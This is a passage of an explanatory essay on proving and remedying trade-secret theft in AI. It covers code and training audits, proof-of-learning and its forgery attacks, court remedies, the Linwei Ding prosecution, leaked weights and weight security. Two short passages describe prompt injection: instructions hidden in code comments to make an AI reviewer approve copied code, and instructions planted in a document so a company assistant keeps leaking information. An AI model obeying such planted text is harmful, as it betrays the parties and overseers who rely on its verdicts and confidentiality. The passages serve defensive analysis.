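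The reviewer can start with a program that compares the structure of the two codebases and ignores names and layout, so that renaming a function does not hide copying. The reviewer then sets aside matches that both companies took from public libraries, looks for shared mistakes, and reads the functions that do the same job in both codebases. For each secret on Alder's list, the reviewer finds how Birch solved the same problem and asks for records showing where the solution came from.

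The reviewer ends up knowing both companies' secrets. In the Autodesk case, only outside lawyers and experts could see the source code, and both companies ran the same risk because they exchanged it simultaneously. Birch would also want the reviewer to stay out of language-model development for a year or two. The reviewer's report can leak secrets too. If it lists everything the reviewer checked, Birch learns what Alder considers valuable, including secrets the engineer never brought. If it explains why a function passed, Alder learns how Birch's function works. It is safer to tell Alder only whether Birch passed and Birch only which functions failed.

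Birch will dispute some findings. The agreement could give it 30 days to produce dated records from before the engineer arrived, and then let a judge or an arbitrator (a private decision-maker) decide. Letting Birch submit new versions repeatedly is a risk, because Birch learns something about Alder's method from each rejection, as a clean team would. The agreement should limit the number of attempts and require Birch to submit its development records with each new version.

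The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Equitable Remedies in Trade Secret Litigation* (2022), written by a group of trade-secret specialists, advises judges to treat extensive ongoing checks as an exception and to specify who pays for them and how long they last. It also recommends that forensic specialists help draft orders for forensic reviews, where there is time, and that the orders respect the privacy of the people under examination. These limits are sensible because an indefinite review keeps costing money and slows honest work. But Birch could pass a short review and start using the recipe once it ends.

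The most important term is the standard for passing. Aurora said its investigator had found no "material" Tesla information on its systems and "no evidence" that anyone had used any. A company could meet that standard by keeping poor records. Uber's expert had to approve the software as free of misappropriation, which is a legal conclusion as well as a technical one. Alder would want a stricter rule that fails any disputed function unless Birch can document an independent source for it. Birch might accept this for fifty functions but not for its whole codebase, because few companies can document where every line came from.

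### Why finding nothing proves little

In October 2017, an Uber spokesperson said that inspectors had spent 60 hours examining its facilities, source code, documents and computers and had found no Google material. Two years later, the software expert reported adverse findings. Both results could be accurate, because the inspectors may have been looking for the downloaded files while the expert looked for methods.

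A reviewer who finds one of Alder's functions in Birch's code has proved that it is there. A reviewer who finds nothing has learned only that it was not in the places they looked, in a form they could recognize. The chance of missing something can be large. Suppose 10 of Birch's 20,000 code files contain Alder's methods in rewritten form, so that somebody has to read them to notice. If the reviewer reads a random 1,000 files, or 5 percent, the chance of missing all ten is about

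0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

The reviewer would have to read about 5,200 files to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten that contain a stolen method. If only one file contained a stolen method, the reviewer would have to read 19,000 to have the same chance of finding it. Reviewers can improve these odds by reading the files that the engineer and her closest colleagues wrote, but then they depend on Birch's records of who wrote what.

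Even someone who reads every file sees only what Birch hands over, just as a forensic examiner sees only the devices that somebody listed.

### What an audit of a trained model would need

An audit of a trained model has to reconstruct the model's history, because the weights do not record it. The reviewer starts with the model that Birch sells and works backward through each saved version to the random numbers at the start. For every stage Birch would have to supply:

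- the exact version of the training code, and the history of changes to it;
- a list of the data files, with a hash of each, so that the reviewer can check for Alder's files and for answers collected from Alder's model;
- the training logs, which record the settings and how the loss fell from step to step;
- the number of chip-hours the stage used (one chip running for one hour).

The reviewer can use chip-hours to look for training runs that Birch left out. If Birch has 10,000 chips, they provide

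10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours

in 90 days. Suppose Birch's declared training runs, experiments, customer service and idle time come to 20.6 million. The missing million chip-hours could be careless bookkeeping or a secret training run, and Birch would have to explain them. If Birch rents its chips, the reviewer can get the totals from the cloud provider's bills, which Birch cannot rewrite.

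This works much better for large runs than for small ones. Adapting Alder's weights might take 20,000 chip-hours, less than 0.1 percent of the total, and Birch could easily hide that by reporting it as idle time. Training on answers collected from Alder's model could use just as few chip-hours. Birch might also do the work on chips that it rented through a subsidiary and never declared, so the reviewer would need its financial accounts too.

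Too little computing can also be suspicious. If Birch had found Alder's recipe by testing forty changes at 100,000 chip-hours each, its records should show about 4 million chip-hours of such tests. If they show only 300,000, enough for three tests, Birch would have to explain how it knew which three to try. It might have a good explanation, since published research can point to the right experiments and some engineers guess well. Checking for missing tests is still one of the few ways to reveal a recipe that someone carried in her head.

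Birch could fake its logs after the lawsuit begins. To guard against this, a company could send a hash of each day's logs to an outside party while it trains. Nobody could read the logs from the hash, but a reviewer could use it to detect any later change. A company that expects to hire from competitors could start doing this now at almost no cost. This method would not catch a company that wrote false logs from the first day.

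### Proving how a model was trained

Researchers have looked for ways to check a training history without repeating the whole run. Hengrui Jia, Mohammad Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed one in *Proof-of-Learning*. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data and settings it used in between. A reviewer picks some of these intervals, starts from the saved weights and repeats the training. If *W* is the set of weights that the developer recorded at the end of an interval and *W*′ is the set that the reviewer got, the interval passes when

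distance(*W*′, *W*) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ is necessary because even an honest run does not repeat exactly: chips add long lists of numbers in varying orders and round them slightly differently. The reviewer concentrates on the intervals where the weights changed most, because swapping in stolen weights would cause a sudden jump that the developer would have to explain. If Birch had divided its $80 million run into 1,000 equal intervals, repeating 20 of them would cost about $1.6 million.

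A forger can also exploit the tolerance. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Rui Zhang, Jian Liu and colleagues fabricated a series of intermediate weights leading from a random start to a finished model, then made small changes to the training data until each step landed within the tolerance of the next set of weights. Birch could use this method to give Alder's stolen weights a false history. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), several of the inventors of proof-of-learning found forgeries that take less computation. They concluded that nobody can prove a check of this kind secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

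Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud (2023) made forgery harder in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They have the developer commit in advance to the number that generates its random choices, so it can't pick a convenient starting point afterward. They also use the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. If Birch trained on the documents logged for an interval, the weights saved at the end of it should show this effect for those documents. Their checks caught every forgery that researchers had published by then. A small amount of undeclared data would be harder to catch, since its effect might fit within the tolerance.

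Another approach removes the tolerance. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh had the developer calculate more precisely than it needed to and record how it rounded the results (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024). A reviewer who follows the same rounding gets identical weights, even on a different type of chip. They showed this on three types of Nvidia chip with models of up to about 117 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a leading commercial model.

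All of these methods require Birch to show a reviewer its data and settings. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it uses cryptography to show that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing the inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents such a proof for training. For an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, proving one training step took about 15 minutes. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, and a large language model can have 100,000 times as many weights.

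A faster and fully secure proof of training would help Alder most against the adapted model, since Birch could not show that its training began with random numbers. It would help less against stolen data. Thudi and colleagues showed that lawful batches can produce nearly the same weights as unlawful ones, so Birch could record a run that never happened unless it had to commit to its data beforehand. The proof would not help against the stolen recipe, because even a perfect one would confirm every training step without showing where the settings came from.

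### A reviewer that can be erased

A human reviewer who has read both companies' training code remembers some of it, just as Alder's engineer does. An AI reviewer could read both sides' files, give a verdict and then lose all access to what it read. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman et al., 2024) explores a related idea in a simulated marketplace. AI agents there inspect information before deciding whether to buy it and forget whatever they do not buy, which a human buyer cannot credibly promise to do.

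For Alder and Birch, a neutral party could run a copy of a model on an isolated computer. The model would read the files only in a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged, so the neutral party would only have to wipe the computer afterward, including saved files and logs. The model could also read all 20,000 of Birch's code files, while a person might read 1,000.

The verdict is the main way secrets could leak. A yes or no for each secret reveals very little, but a written explanation could contain the three or four numbers that make up part of Alder's recipe. However, Birch cannot contest an unexplained finding, and no judge can examine the reasoning if the neutral party has erased everything. The neutral party could keep an encrypted record that only the judge may open, but both companies' secrets would then remain on a drive. Running the review again with a different model would give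 the judge a second opinion without keeping a record, if the original files were still under seal.

Birch might try to manipulate the AI, for example by hiding instructions to approve the code in a programmer's comment. Alder might hide instructions in its list of secrets. The companies would also have to agree on a model, and if both are AI developers, the best one available may belong to one of them or to another competitor. Before relying on the model, they could test it on pairs of programs where they already know whether one copied the other's methods, including some with hidden instructions. This would measure how often it misses copying and how often it reports copying that didn't happen.

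An AI reviewer could compare Birch's settings with Alder's faster than a human expert could. If the settings matched, the reviewer would still need Birch's records to tell whether an engineer had discovered them or remembered them from Alder.

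## When removal fails: payment, import bans, prosecution and guarding weights

Suppose a reviewer finds that Birch's new model still depends on Alder's recipe, and Birch says it cannot train a comparable model without it. A judge who thinks a ban would do too much damage can let Birch keep using the recipe and set the amount it must pay for doing so.

### A royalty in place of a ban

Judge Norgle ordered Hytera to pay a fixed royalty on every radio sold instead of banning the sales. A judge may normally replace a ban with a continuing royalty only in "exceptional circumstances". Yoo (2025), in *Syntel v. TriZetto*, gives the two standard examples: an overriding public interest in letting the use continue, and a user who acquired the secret in good faith and reasonably came to rely on it.

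Birch knew where the drive came from, so the second example doesn't help it. The example might help the startup that innocently built a product on Birch's published model, because a royalty would let the startup stay in business after it receives Alder's warning letter. If hospitals had come to depend on Birch's model, Birch's best argument would be the public interest.

A judge usually sets the royalty rate by asking what the two companies would have agreed on in an honest negotiation. Alder would never have licensed its best model to its closest competitor, so there is no market price to copy. Birch will keep releasing models, and each release could restart the dispute Motorola and Hytera had over whether a new product still draws on the old secret enough for the royalty to apply.

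### The cost the taker avoided

An owner can instead ask for the amount the taker would have spent developing the secret independently. These awards can be very large because they do not require the taker to have sold anything. US appeals courts disagree about whether an owner can get both this money and a ban on future use.

In *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services*, an Indian technology company accessed confidential information belonging to Epic, a software company, and used it to write a comparison of their products. Tata then used the comparison to try to win one of Epic's largest customers. In *PPG v. Jiangsu Tie Mao*, a Chinese company got a former PPG employee to steal technical information, then asked one of PPG's own subcontractors to make "the same molds" it had made for PPG. The subcontractor told PPG. Both owners won the costs the defendants had avoided by taking the information,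 and a ban on its further use. The PPG court reasoned that PPG was not collecting twice, because the money covered past use and the ban covered future use.

The federal appeals court in New York disagreed in 2023. Syntel had been a subcontractor of TriZetto, which makes software for health insurers, and kept using TriZetto's secrets after their contract ended. It destroyed documents during the lawsuit, and a neutral examiner found that it had been building a store of TriZetto's secrets for future projects. A jury awarded TriZetto about $285 million for the research that Syntel had avoided. The appeals court threw this out, because a permanent ban already kept Syntel from profiting and TriZetto's secrets had lost none of their value. On those facts, it said, the award would be "punitive damages under the guise of compensatory damages". TriZetto later won $70 million in lost profits, according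 to Farella Braun + Martel's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?*

In November 2025 the appeals court in New Orleans refused to follow that ruling in another case against Tata. It upheld $56 million in avoided costs and $112 million in exemplary damages for Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), according to Faegre Drinker's *Fifth Circuit Provides Guidance on Damages and Injunctive Relief Under the DTSA* (2025). But 600 Camp's *Injunction, Modified* (2025) explains that the court narrowed the injunction so that Tata could use the technology it had built, because Tata had now paid what honest development would have cost.

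| Case | Appeals court | Money for avoided costs | Ban on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Epic v. Tata* (2020) | Chicago | $140 million, upheld | Four years |
| *PPG v. Jiangsu Tie Mao* (2022) | Philadelphia | About $8.8 million, upheld | No end date |
| *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023) | New York | About $285 million, thrown out | Permanent |
| *CSC v. Tata* (2025) | New Orleans | $56 million, upheld | Narrowed so that Tata can use what it built |

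Tata asked the Supreme Court to settle the question, but the justices declined on June 15, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory* (2026). The answer therefore still depends on where the owner sues.

Suppose Birch copies Alder's weights instead of spending $80 million on its own training run, and a judge stops it before it sells anything. In New York, Alder would probably get a ban but little money, provided the weights are still secret. Exemplary damages could add at most twice that small amount. In New Orleans, Alder could collect $80 million, or up to $240 million if the theft was willful and malicious. Birch might then keep the adapted model, having paid at least as much as an honest competitor would have spent to train one.

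Some trade secret owners prefer an injunction to a larger award. In 2025 a medical-device company accepted a cut in its award from $452 million to $59.4 million in exchange for a permanent injunction, according to IPWatchdog's *Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2025).

Yoo accepts that damages should not overcompensate an owner but worries that the New York rule makes theft cheaper and that companies will plan around it. Birch, for example, could keep Alder's secrets confidential and sell nothing until it knew whether Alder had noticed. Yoo suggests that judges award legal fees, exemplary damages or royalties more often. Fees are a weak substitute because they don't grow with the value of the secret, so a $5 million bill would do little to deter a company that hoped to save $80 million.

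### What one secret is worth

An owner that proves theft can still lose its damages award if it valued the secrets only as a group. Trinseo, a plastics maker, accused the engineering company Kellogg Brown & Root and others of taking ten secrets about making polycarbonate. The jury found that they had taken four and awarded more than $75 million. But Trinseo's damages estimate assumed that they had taken all ten, so the jury had no basis for valuing the four, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Left with Nothing but an Injunction* (2026). The trial judge struck out the whole award, and the appeals court in New Orleans agreed in January 2026, leaving Trinseo with only its injunction.

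In an August filing at the Supreme Court, Trinseo (2026) replied that plants in its industry buy the technology as a package, so the individual secrets have no separate prices. It also argued that appeals courts in other parts of the country are more lenient.

Alder would have the same problem, and a model makes it worse because training methods affect one another. Suppose a data filter and a training schedule each add $10 million to a model's value when a developer uses only one of them, and $50 million when it uses both. The jury finds that Birch stole only the schedule. If Birch already had an equally good filter of its own, the schedule was worth

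$50 million − $10 million = $40 million.

If Birch had no such filter, it was worth $10 million. Averaging the two values, a method the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing joint gains, gives $25 million, which is not the value in either case.

If Alder claims ten secrets, the jury could find for Alder on any of 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations, and Alder's expert needs a way to value each one. With four secrets there are only 15 combinations, few enough to train a small test model for each. Alder should therefore sue over a few secrets that it can value separately, even if Birch took more. Avoided costs are somewhat easier to divide among the secrets than value is, because Alder's records show what it spent finding each setting, though the two sides would still argue over how to divide the cost of failed experiments.

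### Stopping goods at the border

The US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, can bar imports made with stolen trade secrets, but it cannot award money. Its orders apply to the goods, so they are useful against a foreign company that has no property in the United States and ignores the case. The owner of the secrets has to show that the imports harm or threaten an American industry. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), a federal appeals court let the commission ban cast steel railway wheels even though the theft had happened in China.

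The commission's best-known trade-secret order came from a dispute between two Korean companies, LG and SK Innovation. LG accused SK of hiring away its battery staff and using its secrets. Because SK destroyed evidence, the commission entered a default against it, much as Judge Davila did against AllRide. In February 2021 the commission barred imports of SK's batteries and their components for ten years, with exceptions of four years for Ford and two for Volkswagen so that the carmakers could find other suppliers. SK needed imported components to run the battery factories it was building in Georgia.

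The president has 60 days to veto such an order. The companies settled on the last day, and SK agreed to pay LG 2 trillion won (about $1.8 billion), partly as royalties. SK kept its know-how and went on making batteries, but losing the American market for ten years would have cost it so much that it was willing to pay LG for permission to stay.

An import ban would not stop Birch from bringing in stolen weights over the internet. The commission has power over "articles", and in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) the federal appeals court for patent cases held, by two judges to one, that the word means material things, which excludes data sent electronically. ClearCorrect, which makes clear plastic braces, sent scans of patients' teeth from Texas to Pakistan, where staff made digital models of how the teeth should move. ClearCorrect then downloaded the models in Texas and printed them in plastic.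 The commission had tried to block the downloads because they infringed a competitor's patents. Judge Pauline Newman dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law to cover new kinds of trade as they appeared.

*ClearCorrect* concerned patents, but trade-secret complaints depend on the same word, "articles." If Birch moved abroad and put the adapted model inside a phone or a robot, the commission could stop them at the border, but it could not stop Birch from selling the model's answers to Americans from a foreign data center. Congress could change the definition to include data, but customs officers inspect physical goods, so an order against data would probably have to bind internet providers. Internet companies opposed the commission's position in *ClearCorrect* for that reason.

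### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Unlike private owners, prosecutors can get a thief sent to prison. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, was the defendant in the first United States trial for stealing AI secrets as economic espionage.

In the spring of 2022, Ding began copying text from Google's internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They said 105 of these were trade secrets, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reported. The secrets described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer,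 according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Meanwhile, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. A jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding finished uploading in April 2023, but the evidence that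 he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and October. He downloaded the files after that, but Chhabria said prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

The seven theft counts stood, each with a maximum of ten years. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had lost nothing and citing the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product, according to MLex (2026). On September 1 he was sentenced to a year in prison minus one day and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay Google's losses of nearly $190,000, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller reports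 a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction.

Anthony Levandowski received a longer sentence for stealing trade secrets from Google's self-driving project. In 2020 Judge Alsup, who called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", sentenced him to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay $756,499.22 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced to 18 Months in Jail*. Alsup let him wait until the pandemic eased to begin his sentence, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it.

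Punishment may discourage other engineers from stealing, and a conviction makes it harder for a thief to get another job with access to secrets. A criminal investigation can also help with removal, because agents with a warrant can seize devices without relying on the suspect's list of them. But a prison sentence doesn't remove stolen material or knowledge from the people who have it. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* observes that the material "is still gone regardless of which statute applies". If Ding had briefed a team of engineers in Shanghai, his year in prison would not affect what they knew. The trial record suggests that Google was lucky, since he seems to have built nothing with what he took.

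### Defendants out of reach

An owner who wins damages may not be able to collect them. Groomore was bankrupt by the time Moement won its verdict, and few engineers could repay the cost of a training run. A foreign company may have the money but keep it in its own country. PPG won its $8.8 million by default, and a winner in that position has to find the defendant's property in the United States or ask a court in the defendant's country to enforce the judgment. Motorola won damages for Hytera's sales abroad and was still trying to collect most of them five years after the verdict.

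Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, the US government can also sanction foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. It first used the law on February 24, 2026, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The targets were a Russian broker of hacking tools, its owner and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. An employee of a US defense contractor had stolen eight "zero-day exploits", methods of attacking software through flaws that nobody has yet patched, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

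In October the government sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, together with the startup investor MiraclePlus and three related funds. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The government did not need a trial, and it did not have to prove an intent to help the Chinese government, which Chhabria had found missing. Sanctions on an investor may make other investors more careful about founders who promise to copy a former employer. Sanctions have little effect on a company that never wanted American money, and they don't require anyone to delete files.

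### When the weights are public

Every remedy so far assumes that the secret has not become public. In October 2022 someone broke into the systems of NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images, and its image models spread over file-sharing networks. The company had opened its image service only days earlier. Hobbyists soon ran the models on their own computers and blended them into new ones by averaging the weights. NovelAI had built its models on Stable Diffusion, a freely available image model, so even a lineage test would have to distinguish what the blends took from NovelAI and what all these models inherited from Stable Diffusion.

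In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan for downloading them through a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but each person who downloads a file on such a network also passes pieces of it to others, so there was no central copy to delete. Within weeks programmers had the smallest version running on laptops. That July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

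LLaMA's weights were probably not a trade secret after Meta had sent them to so many researchers. Alder's weights would be a trade secret until they leaked. Yoo notes that anyone who mishandles a secret, including a thief, can end its protection. Courts have a little room to protect a leaked secret when the leak is recent or few people have seen it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court reversed an order against a man who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the program had already spread so widely that its contents were probably no longer secret. Alder could still sue the person who leaked the weights and any company that used them before the leak, but it could do little about the thousands of people who downloaded them afterwards, even if it could identify them.

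A leak could also help Birch, because once the secret is out, an injunction against Birch would need to last only long enough to cancel its head start. Birch would be liable if it had caused the leak, but if it could hide its part, it might gain from spreading the secret. Leaked weights would not reveal the training schedule or the thirty-seven failed experiments, so Alder could keep protecting those.

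### Guarding the weights

Since nobody can recall leaked weights, it makes sense to spend much more on preventing this theft than on preventing one that a court could reverse. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw. They defined five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop:

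1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who attack whatever is easy;
3. criminal groups and insiders;
4. the ordinary operations of the most capable spy agencies;
5. those agencies' highest-priority operations.

Alder's engineer with her drive belongs to the third level. Nevo and his colleagues thought no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that reaching it would require help from national-security agencies. Their main advice was to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, reduce the number of people with access to them, and harden the software through which everyone else uses the model.

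Some developers have since moved in this direction. In May 2025 Anthropic announced a stricter security standard for its strongest model, with more than a hundred controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic did not design the standard to stop a government that specifically targeted the company.

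Limits on outgoing data suit weights because weights are bulky. Suppose Alder's service sends out 200 gigabytes of answers a day, and the machines that hold its one-terabyte model can send nothing else. A thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic would need

1,000 gigabytes / 2 gigabytes a day = 500 days.

The same limit does not protect the recipe. Federal prosecutors have accused three Silicon Valley engineers of stealing secrets from Google and other companies, partly by photographing computer screens, according to ALTO Litigation's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*. A three-page recipe would take three photographs. At 5,000 characters per screen and two characters per byte, a terabyte of weights would take 400 million.

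AI assistants inside a company give employees another way to take recipes and records. *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, a guide from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes an employee who asks the company's assistant about one part of a process at a time, over many sessions. She opens no documents and moves no files, so she doesn't trigger an alarm for bulk downloads. If the assistant can read everything, it may also find material she would never have found herself. Many assistants let users export their saved history to another account. An employee could also plant instructions in a document that make the assistant keep leaking information after she has left.

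The measures that make such theft harder also help in court, because they count as the "reasonable measures" in the definition of a trade secret. ALTO Litigation reports that the appeals court in Chicago recently rejected a claim from a company that had not proved its information met that definition. The logs also help to prove the theft. Quinn Emanuel says that questions outside an employee's job, or an export just before she resigns, are evidence of the willfulness that can triple an award.

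| Measure | How it prevents theft | What it gives Alder in court |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can reach the weights | Leaves fewer people to bribe or hack | Proof of reasonable measures and a short list of suspects |
| Logs of files, questions and exports | Employees know that someone can trace them | Dates, names and signs of willfulness |
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying the weights takes months | A record of unusual traffic |
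| A slightly different copy for each person | Discourages those who know about it | Evidence of whose copy leaked |

Alder can use hidden markers to trace a leak by giving each employee who may read its recipe a slightly different copy. Eight harmless details that can each take one of two forms, such as the order of two settings, give 2^8 = 256 versions, enough for all of those employees. If one of these versions turns up in Birch's files, Alder knows whose copy it was. Alder can mark copies of the weights in the same way, with tiny changes that don't affect the model's answers. The markers are lost if someone remembers the recipe and writes it down in her own words.

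If the engineer pasted secrets into an outside chatbot, the provider holds the evidence, and she can delete her account. Quinn Emanuel advises owners to demand that the provider preserve the evidence before she learns that anyone is investigating. It also warns that an employer can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees from an employee whose contract omits the notice of whistleblowers' rights that federal law requires.

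Meeting the court's standard does not make the weights safe. "Reasonable measures" means roughly what a careful business does against ordinary theft, around the second or third of RAND's security levels, and a spy agency could get past that. Alder also has too little reason to go further, because a leak would hurt people other than Alder. If the weights were published, anyone could strip the model's safeguards, and Alder could neither update it nor switch it off. This is the main argument for the government to set minimum security for the most capable models and to help developers reach it. A California law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Outsiders can then compare those protections, but the law sets no minimum. Strict security also has drawbacks. Engineers who can't open the weights find it harder to study and repair a model, and a rule that only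 the richest developers can afford to follow would protect them from smaller competitors.

### Where the threat of a lawsuit works

Alder's most likely opponent is a competitor in the same city that has customers, investors and money to lose. In 2025 a California court added $195 million to a $605 million verdict against the oil company Phillips 66, and a jury in another case awarded $224 million against Walmart, according to IPWatchdog. Lawsuits also change what companies do before any verdict. OpenAI withdrew its offer to Xuechen Li, Nvidia put Mohammad Moniruzzaman on leave, and Uber fired Levandowski less than three weeks after Judge Alsup's order. A company that expects to sell shares or sign large customers has to disclose a serious lawsuit, and its lawyers will usually tell it to stay away from the files.

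Nobody can count the thefts that fear of a lawsuit prevented, and some cases suggest that this fear may not be enough. A court barred Tata from using Epic's information in 2017, and CSC sued Tata over other secrets in 2019. The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker when theft is hard to prove. Birch has good reason to refuse a drive of weights that a lineage test could identify, but much less to fear from hiring the engineer and letting her work.
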